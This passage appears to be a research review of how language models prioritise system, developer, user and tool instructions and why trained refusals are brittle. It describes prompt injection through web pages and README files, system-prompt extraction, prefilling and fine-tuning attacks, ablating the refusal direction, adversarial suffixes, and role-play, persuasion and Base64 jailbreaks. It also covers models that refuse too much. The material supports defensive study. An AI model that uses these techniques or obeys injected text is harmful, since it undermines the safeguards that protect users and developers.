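Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned the order into a rule about sets of answers. Each role's instructions allow some answers and exclude others. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, C₁ the set that the highest role allows, C₂ the set that the next role allows, and so on. The model works down the order:

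Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one answer is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A role's constraints therefore narrow the choice of answers only if at least one answer would remain. Suppose the system message contains the PIN 2878 and forbids revealing it, the developer requires every reply to be in JSON (a format for structured data), and the user asks for the PIN.

1. The system message allows every answer that doesn't reveal the PIN. These answers form B₁.
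2. The developer allows only valid JSON. Many JSON answers don't reveal the PIN, so B₂ consists of those.
3. The user's request allows only answers that state the PIN. B₂ contains none, so the model sets the request aside and B₃ is the same as B₂.

The model can now give any JSON answer that keeps the secret, such as one with a single field that declines the request. Refusing in an ordinary sentence would protect the PIN but break the developer's rule. If the user had asked for a joke, the third step would have narrowed the choice to JSON answers that contain a joke.

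Taken literally, the rule sometimes makes a model ignore a harmless request along with a forbidden one. If the user asks for the PIN and also wants the reply in Spanish, no remaining answer satisfies both requests, so the model ignores both. Applying the rule to one instruction at a time solves this problem.

Tool outputs are a harder case. Suppose the user wants a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to add a link to another site. A summary with the link is still a summary, so the instruction only narrows the set of answers, and under the rule the model should follow it. But Wallace and colleagues give this kind of instruction as an example of an attack, and they trained their model to ignore every instruction on a web page. The rule gives the same result only if instructions from a higher role already forbid obeying tool outputs, as the Model Spec does by default.

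### Training against an attacker that revises its attempts

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to teaching models which instructions take priority, since developers can create a conflict and reward the model for following the right instruction. Guo and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. The model may fail a task because the task itself is difficult, which teaches it nothing about priority. It may learn to refuse everything, since refusing keeps most secrets. A language model used to grade the answers also makes mistakes. In one of their examples, a system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the grader ruled that the attack had succeeded.

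They therefore used simple tasks that a short program can grade. Training works as follows:

1. Beforehand, a language model drafts the tasks. Each has a high-priority instruction (never use a certain word, say, or guard a PIN), an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a Python program that grades the answer. The researchers keep a task only if its program correctly grades some sample answers, and then review it by hand.
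2. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails proposes a message for the slot. A tool tries the message on the current version of the model in training and returns the grade. The attacker revises its message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The attacker's final message goes into the slot. The model in training answers several times, the program grades each answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful kind more likely.

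The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. Using an attacker is another reason to keep the tasks simple, because if a task involved counting, the attacker could win by making the model count thousands of words.

Another group of tasks penalizes needless refusal. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user wants a made-up four-digit number for testing. The attacker rewrites this harmless request so that it looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness (the share of tests in which the model followed the higher-priority instruction) rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

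They applied the full training to GPT-5-Mini, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who revise their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

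The human attackers were 127 paid workers, who shared a bonus, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke. They succeeded less often against the trained model than against the original, even though they made more attempts per task, an average of 52 compared with 33. However, their tasks came from the same 19 types as the training tasks, so the result shows that the model can withstand new attacks in familiar situations. Evidence on unfamiliar situations is more mixed. In a separate set of conversations, robustness rose from 84% to 95% when users contradicted the system message, but stayed at 86% when developers did.

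On OpenAI's internal test of injections into agents, which uses a fixed set of attacks, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. Injection can still work against the trained model, which Guo and colleagues call GPT-5-Mini-R. When they trained an attacker model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. Having a second copy of the model check each answer slowed the attacker down and reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

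### How often models keep to the order

Researchers outside OpenAI have found much larger failures. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 ordinary writing tasks with conflicting requirements. The system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one requirement, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two requirements conflicted, they followed the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model.

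The content of a requirement often mattered more than whether it came from the system message or the user. When both requirements came from the user, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals and more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and they often followed these preferences even when the system message required the opposite. The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to hierarchy training, but even these models obeyed the system message less than half the time.

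Newer models do better, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. The models followed the higher-priority instruction 32.9% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the configuration. They passed similar tasks without a conflict more than 96% of the time on average, so the conflicts caused most of the failures.

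| Model | User contradicts system message | Tool output contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's scores show that a model can follow its system message well and still be easy to redirect through a web page or an email. The second column matters more for an agent, because web pages and emails can contain text written by strangers. The perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 is impressive, but the benchmark presents each instruction in four fixed ways, and no attacker revised them in response to Claude's answers.

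How often models resist also depends heavily on the kind of instruction. When a tool output told a support agent to close other customers' tickets, the models resisted 94.0% of the time. They resisted only 45.4% of the time when it told them to misreport what they had read, and 45.9% when it told them to answer in another language. If the models were tracking where instructions came from, the gap should be much smaller. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks. McCauley and colleagues also note that providers' safety training may cover some of the actions in their tests.

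Adding a detailed warning about tool outputs to the system message raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but a developer can't assume that a warning that protects one model will protect another. Grok's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

The models did not reliably follow instructions about tools, even without any hostile tool output. When the system message banned all tool calls and the user asked for one, the models followed the ban only 53.2% of the time. The harness can enforce such a ban without a better prompt by not offering the tools.

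Each of these tests contains a single user request. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looks at longer conversations and argues that existing defences collapse in them. Its main example is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a special embedding for each role, which resolved 26.8% of conflicts correctly in single exchanges and 12.6% in longer conversations.

To explain the drop, Liu and colleagues deleted one role's text at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. In longer conversations, deleting the user's text often changed them more than deleting the system message did. The researchers take this as a sign that the order of priority has reversed, which seems too strong. The user's text contains the task, so deleting it should change the answer a great deal, and the user's text had more influence even in many cases where the model obeyed the system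 message.

Their own results also show no general collapse in longer conversations, where the ordinary Llama model did better (31.2%) than in single exchanges (15.1%). Some failures in long conversations are not failures of priority. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, models followed even a single instruction from the first turn less reliably as the conversation went on, with accuracy falling by up to 12%.

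Liu and colleagues' remedy needs no training. When a lower role has more influence than a higher one, software adjusts the token probabilities in favour of the higher role. With this adjustment, the ordinary Llama model resolved 50.7% of conflicts correctly in longer conversations. This is a large gain, but the model still got about half of them wrong.

### Reasoning about the conflict first

A model that reasons before it answers could use that reasoning to work out which instruction takes priority. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to do this. They started with 7,192 requests that came with a checkable rule in the system message, and had another model rewrite half of them so that the user contradicted the rule. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted passages,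 and the user asks for a meal plan with no special formatting. During training, the model reasons about how the two instructions relate, and a program rewards it if its answer follows the system message.

The table shows how often models resolved conflicts correctly in IHEval, a benchmark not used in training. The reminder is a few lines in the system message that tell the model to consider the conflict and give the system message precedence.

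| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The smaller models did much better with training than with the reminder alone. The largest already did well with the reminder, which suggests that it could resolve the conflicts but sometimes needed prompting to do so. Written reasoning and conflicting examples both matter in training. Qwen3-8B reached only 45.3% when trained without the reasoning and 54.0% without the conflicting examples. Making the trained model reason for longer brought no significant gain.

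The training data contained nothing about safety, but some of the improvement carried over to resisting attacks. On Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game, the success rate of injections against Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to 32.6%. The rate against Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, rose from 39.5% to 57.9%. That model also answered many more legitimate requests after the training, so it may have resisted attacks earlier mostly because it refused so many requests of any kind.

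Zheng and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B improved from 40.6% to 84.5% on conflicts in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested the same method on longer conversations from the same benchmark and measured only 51.7%, perhaps because they averaged several ways of scoring the answers. Neither figure measures how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Zheng and colleagues say they still need to test automated attacks, and Guo and colleagues criticise the conflicts in Zheng's training data as fixed and not very adversarial. Attackers can also imitate reasoning, as Ye and colleagues showed in experiments with forged reasoning.

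### Secrets in the system message

Some attackers want to read the system message because it may contain private business rules or even passwords, and because knowing its contents can help with other attacks. Many developers therefore tell the model not to reveal it. A model that then repeats its instructions at a user's request has put a lower-priority instruction above a higher one, so Wallace and colleagues treat such leaks as failures of the hierarchy. They still wanted models to answer basic questions about the system message, such as whether a browser tool is available. If the developer never asked for confidentiality, the user's request doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions, and the model can repeat them without violating the hierarchy.

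In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed the system message's restrictions on disclosing information 82.0% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 followed them 78.7% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B 99.3%.

Training can raise these figures, but the model can still read the secret. A database can check a user's permissions and withhold a record, whereas a model told not to reveal the PIN 2878 has the PIN in its context, where attention can draw on it for every token of the answer. Nothing outside the model checks whether the user may have the PIN, so it stays secret only as long as the model follows the instruction.

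A filter on the output helps only a little. It can search each answer for the digits 2878, but the model could write the number in words, reverse it, or answer questions about one digit at a time. The basic PIN task in *IH-Challenge* has a similar gap because it counts only the exact four-digit sequence as a leak, so a model that spelled the number out would pass. Guo and colleagues include separate tasks for partial disclosure.

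It is safer to keep the secret out of the context. If an agent needs a password to use a booking service, the harness can add the password when it carries out the tool call, so the model never receives it. Developers can't do this with text the model has memorised from its training data, because that text is stored in the weights. They also can't withhold the model's working instructions, because the model has to read them to follow them, so it is prudent to write those instructions assuming that a determined user will eventually see them.

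### Conflicts the order does not settle

The order of roles gives no clear answer when a user asks a coding agent to follow a project's installation steps. These steps are usually in the README file, which reaches the model as a tool output, the role with the least authority. If the model ignores every instruction in tool outputs, it can't do what the user asked, but if it gives the whole file the user's authority, it will also obey any line an attacker has added.

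McCauley and colleagues distinguish material that an assistant is given to work with from sources that have been given authority over the task. For example, a system message may require the assistant to obey the decisions of an authenticated permission checker. The checker's output then has authority because a higher role granted it, while a document that merely claims to contain such a decision has none.

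This distinction helps only partly with the README, because the user has delegated some authority without stating its limits. Installing a library the README lists is clearly part of the job, and sending the user's private settings to a stranger clearly isn't. Running a script that changes the computer's security settings could be either. All three instructions have the same role label, so the model has to judge what the user meant.

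The order of priority also depends on the harness labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text in a privileged role more influence, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. If the harness labels a poisoned rule file as the team's own, better hierarchy training would not help and might make the model follow the attacker's instructions more reliably.

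Other conflicts arise within a single role. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, give the example of a group chat where administrators, moderators and ordinary members all count as "user". Coding agents may likewise read several rule files with different authority. Zhang and colleagues propose that the harness attach a priority number to each instruction. They tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels and no disguised attacks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, according to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 completed 39.5%, although it reportedly scores above 99% on tests with two levels.

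These scores understate how often models follow each instruction, because a model fails a task if it breaks even one of the instructions that should take priority. The coding tasks have six such instructions on average. A model that followed each of them 86% of the time, independently, would complete only about 40% of the tasks. But an agent that has to follow many rules at once can also fail often, even if it usually follows each one. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also fell by more than 8% when only the format of the priority labels changed.

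When two instructions have equal priority, a model needs another rule to choose between them. Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both have the model follow the later instruction. OpenAI (2025) tells models to default to inaction when its own highest-level principles conflict. Both rules can cause problems in agents. The first favours whoever writes last. Under the second, an agent might stop halfway through moving a database, which could do more damage than following either instruction.

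## Why trained refusals are brittle

An instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions a model should follow. Developers also train models to refuse some requests no matter who makes them, such as a request for help breaking into a house. Attackers have found several easy ways around this training. Research into why these attacks work has focused on the first few words of a model's answer and on its hidden states just before the answer begins.

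### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach refusal mainly through supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of an example refusal more likely, and preference training, which favours refusals over harmful answers. Neither method requires the model to change more than the opening of its answers if that is enough to produce refusals.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few words of its answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the answers of the base version, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary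 writing that people who decline a request seldom go on to fulfil it, so they continue the refusal.

Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few tokens. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues gave the aligned model (the one with safety training) and the base model the same harmful answers, one token at a time. At each position, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token *v* are:

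D = Σ p_aligned(v) · log( p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens, and D is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that training cuts the probability of the first token of a harmful answer to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any test that consists only of harmful questions. But if something else supplies the first token, the model is certain to complete the answer.

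Real models partly behave this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply these opening tokens, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also let users write the start of an answer.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so their examples don't show a model changing course partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

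Further training can also undo a refusal quickly. After six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. In a longer run, the rate reached 88.9% without any restraint, but only 4.6% when Qi and colleagues strongly restrained changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. This is better evidence that the first tokens matter than the comparison of probabilities, because it shows that intervening on them changes the outcome.

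### Why later tokens teach so little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this shallowness. It defines alignment as shallow when the aligned model's probabilities are close to those of the training data at early positions and close to those of the base model at late positions. The model therefore refuses as its developers intended at early positions, but training has changed little at late ones.

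They trace the second condition to what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it has begun. In its ideal form, for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model always gives the next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, a token changes the model only as far as the model failed to expect it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.8 when p is 0.2, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.
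2. A base model doesn't expect a refusal, so the first tokens push hard. After "I cannot", it already expects the rest, so later tokens push weakly.
3. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are also hard to move, even by updates that come from the early tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of the late probabilities to the weights is below C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the model's raw scores can change.
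4. After one update, the late probabilities are therefore almost where they started, and the same argument applies to the next update.

The paper concludes that training changes the early tokens and leaves the later ones close to the base model. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. It assumes a learning rate small enough, given the number of steps, to limit how far training can move the model in total.

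Real text is less predictable than the assumption requires, since there are many ways to word a refusal. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They regard values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text and call the result a "soft" version of their assumption.

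The softer version supports the explanation but not the theorem. A token with a probability of 0.5 still pushes more than half as strongly as one at 0.2. With ε at 0.5, the proof's central inequality holds for every probability distribution, so it no longer rules anything out. Consistency probably makes late tokens less informative, but not useless.

Training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard form on three models. The staged form suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between token positions 20 and 100.

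### Recovering partway through an answer

Qi and colleagues proposed training on recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They used 256 of these, along with harmless requests to preserve the model's other abilities. When they again supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on ordinary questions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

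Refusal training mainly protects the start of an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a harmful continuation can begin late, after the model has produced a long refusal. When a short harmful passage appeared at that point, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued from it more than 75% of the time, following the most recent text even though it contradicted the refusal.

To fix this, they train the model on such interruptions. For each harmful request, they try inserting a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal and pick the point where the current model most strongly favours continuing the harmful passage. They then train the model to return to the refusal from that point. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

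| Further training | Random point, 25 tokens | Random point, 100 tokens | Start of answer, 25 tokens | Start of answer, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from the start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training it to recover at the start of a response also helped at later points, though much less than training aimed at those points. On Gemma-2-9b-it, attacks at the start succeeded somewhat more often after training on the worst point than after Qi's method (13.8% against 7.1% for 25 tokens). Lyu and colleagues present their method as a first step rather than a finished defence.

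When a model continues a harmful answer, its hidden states may still indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The hidden states at these tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answers got longer. The hidden states at the answers' own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

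### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal signal that makes a model refuse. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

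r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

If hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0). Only the first number would distinguish the two groups. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and each layer and token position gives its own candidate for r. The researchers chose the candidate that worked best in two tests on further instructions. Removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, with as little other change as possible.

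They found such a direction in all 13 open models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed it, models answered harmful requests and still did about as well as before on most tests of general ability. Anyone with a model's weights can make this removal permanent, and the computation costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

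Removing the direction did not always remove refusal. On one set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without a system message, but only 22.6% of the time with its default message, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied at similar rates with and without its default message. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

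Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested that possibility in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represents the instruction as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the harmfulness direction comes from a token in the instruction and the refusal direction from a token after it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

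*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar pair of signals through the layers of three models. The two signals pointed in nearly opposite directions in early layers but were almost unrelated in deep layers. Recognising harm therefore need not trigger a refusal when the model chooses a token.

Refusal may involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones with up to five dimensions in which every direction they sampled could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as breaches of safety policy and tasks beyond the model's abilities, but pushing along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

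*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests how both results could be true. It compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The two shared a direction in the earlier layers and separated mainly in the upper layers, as if the model computes whether to refuse before it computes the reason.

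If attacks work by suppressing one direction, developers can train models to refuse without it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, so the model had to rebuild its refusal each time. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack. *HARC* (2026) instead trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together, so recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

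### Refusals undone by meaningless text

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a string of characters to a harmful request could make a model answer instead of refusing. A computer search produces these strings, called adversarial suffixes, and most of them are meaningless to a human reader. The attack worked without persuading the model of anything, which was early evidence that refusal did not rest on a stable understanding of the request.

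Qi and colleagues note that the search for an adversarial suffix typically aims only to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. This would not be enough if safety training protected the whole answer. Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction stayed strong with a random suffix of the same length, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. Attention heads that normally fed the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This explanation may not generalize, since it comes from one suffix and one small model.

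Defences against these suffixes have improved a great deal. Recovery training by Qi and colleagues cut the suffixes' success rate from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests, and training by Lyu and colleagues cut it from 34.5% to 2.5% on another. Neither kind of training used suffixes.

The attack still works on some recent models that lack such training. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a 43.5% success rate on Qwen3-8B. Further training on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety lowered the rate to 3.4%, but the model's score on a test of needless refusals rose from 1.6% to 44.8%. Attackers have also moved on to readable text, such as the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. Some requests avoid refusal simply because they are unlike anything in the safety training data.

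### Does reasoning first make refusals firmer?

Several 2026 studies tested whether models that reason before answering use that reasoning to detect harmful requests.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused. They pushed the model's hidden states away from refusal and varied how they treated its written reasoning.

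| Written reasoning | Hidden states pushed away from refusal? | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew during the push | Yes | 94% |
| Reused from the row above | No | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to have kept the model refusing. But reasoning altered by the push led the model to comply almost half the time, without any further interference. The main comparison has no run with neither the push nor the reasoning, so part of the rise from 39% to 70% may come from removing the reasoning.

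Reasoning can strengthen a refusal, but it may rarely change whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token in four open models. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or answer, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token itself gave almost no clue, so the information was in the hidden state.

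Some requests are obviously harmful, so a refusal can be predicted early even if the reasoning matters. To test whether it does, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and generated several final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers generated from the same point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The apparent stance changed at least once in 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts, but 71% to 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the outcome.

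The models' usual outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Where the outcome changed, three models became more willing to answer both kinds, and gpt-oss-20b became less willing to answer either.

Reasoning can make the start of an answer even more vulnerable. *First Token Matters* compared three distilled reasoning models, which learn from a stronger model's reasoning, with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds showed a similar refusal signal while reading a harmful request, but the signal dropped in the reasoning models at the first token of the output. Most of their outputs began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright".

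When the researchers made the output start with a single safety-related word instead, the share of harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. As in Qi's experiments, a few opening tokens had a large effect. Reasoning adds text before the answer, but the model continues from that text too.

Training a model on written reasoning about safety can reduce needless refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning, and preference training as ways to teach three base models to refuse. After fine-tuning on reasoning, Gemma-2-9B needlessly refused 0.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 36.0% after plain fine-tuning and 31.6% after preference training. But disguised harmful requests still succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% after preference training. The preference-trained version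 also used a different number of training examples, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

### One structure or many

Safety training may change a model's output more than its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, describes accounts of this kind as "model- and intervention-specific research hypotheses rather than settled explanations".

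This caution is warranted because nearly all the experiments used open models, many with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger or closed models. It may also hold less well when a model calls tools. Even among small models, the same intervention can have different effects. When Wu, Xie and colleagues pushed ambiguous prompts towards "harmful", Qwen and Mistral mostly refused the ones they took as harmful, while Llama mostly answered them with a warning. In *First Token Matters*, the drop in the refusal signal was more than nine times as large for one pair of models as for another.

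Finding a refusal direction in 13 models from five families is unlikely to be a coincidence. One direction is enough to control refusal in each of those models, and the later work on cones shows that other directions can do so too. These findings do not show that the models share a structure, or that an attack or repair designed for one model will work on another.

Nguyen and colleagues' results weaken this assumption even for a single model. Each training method gave the same base model a different refusal direction, and training on reasoning produced the one least like the others. A developer who changes the safety training may therefore need to measure the refusal mechanism again. Checking the effect of a harmful opening is easier because it requires control over only the start of the answer, not access to the hidden states.

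## Unfamiliar wording, long conversations and repeated attempts

Some inputs get past a trained refusal even when the attacker cannot change the model's weights or write the start of its answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes their success to two causes. Competing objectives arise when a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. Mismatched generalisation arises when the model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training never covered.

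Wei and colleagues could not inspect how developers had trained the closed models they studied, so they tested the idea indirectly, by designing attacks that successfully used each cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis. Neither cause explains why a request might fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth, which has more to do with random sampling.

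### When helpfulness pulls against refusal

Developers reward a model for following harmless instructions as well as for refusing harmful ones. The training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, also penalised the model for diverging from its base version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Training would therefore teach a refusal only where the reward outweighed those penalties. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data would not remove this conflict, because the objective itself causes it.

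An attacker can exploit the conflict between helping and refusing by making refusal look like a failure to help. In role play, the user asks the model to stay in character as someone who would not refuse. In persuasion, the user gives a reason why helping would be right. Other attacks restrict how the model may word its answer. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that such restrictions made GPT-4 answer 8 of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the restrictions to encourage apologies, it answered none.

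One popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but never with Claude v1.3. Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so its developers may have trained it to reject the format. For every harmful request, at least one of the 28 attacks still worked on Claude.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried several of these older attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Three automatic judges graded the answers to 50 harmful requests. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

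| Type of attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested fiction | 72% | 0% | 50% |
| Persuasion | 68% | 2% | 36% |
| Rare languages | 96% | 58% | 0% |
| 20 examples of harmful answers | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Fiction and persuasion still work fairly often according to the language model's grading, but the classifier's grading shows almost no successes. We can't tell which is more accurate without human labels for the individual answers. The persuasion figures also count a request as a success if any of its five versions worked.

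Larger models resist the older attacks much better. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), two automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models. However, the paper's newer attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model tested. Developers seem to have blocked particular attacks without resolving the underlying conflict. In a small example of this from *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fully complied with two of five harmful requests at the first message, one presented as graduate research and the other as a network test.

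### Where safety training does not reach

Pre-training covers many languages, codes and file formats. Safety training uses far less text, so a model may be able to read harmful requests in forms where it has never learned to refuse them.

The clearest case is encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave a harmful answer only 3% of the time. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and gave a harmful answer 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag harmful content in an encoding it can't read.

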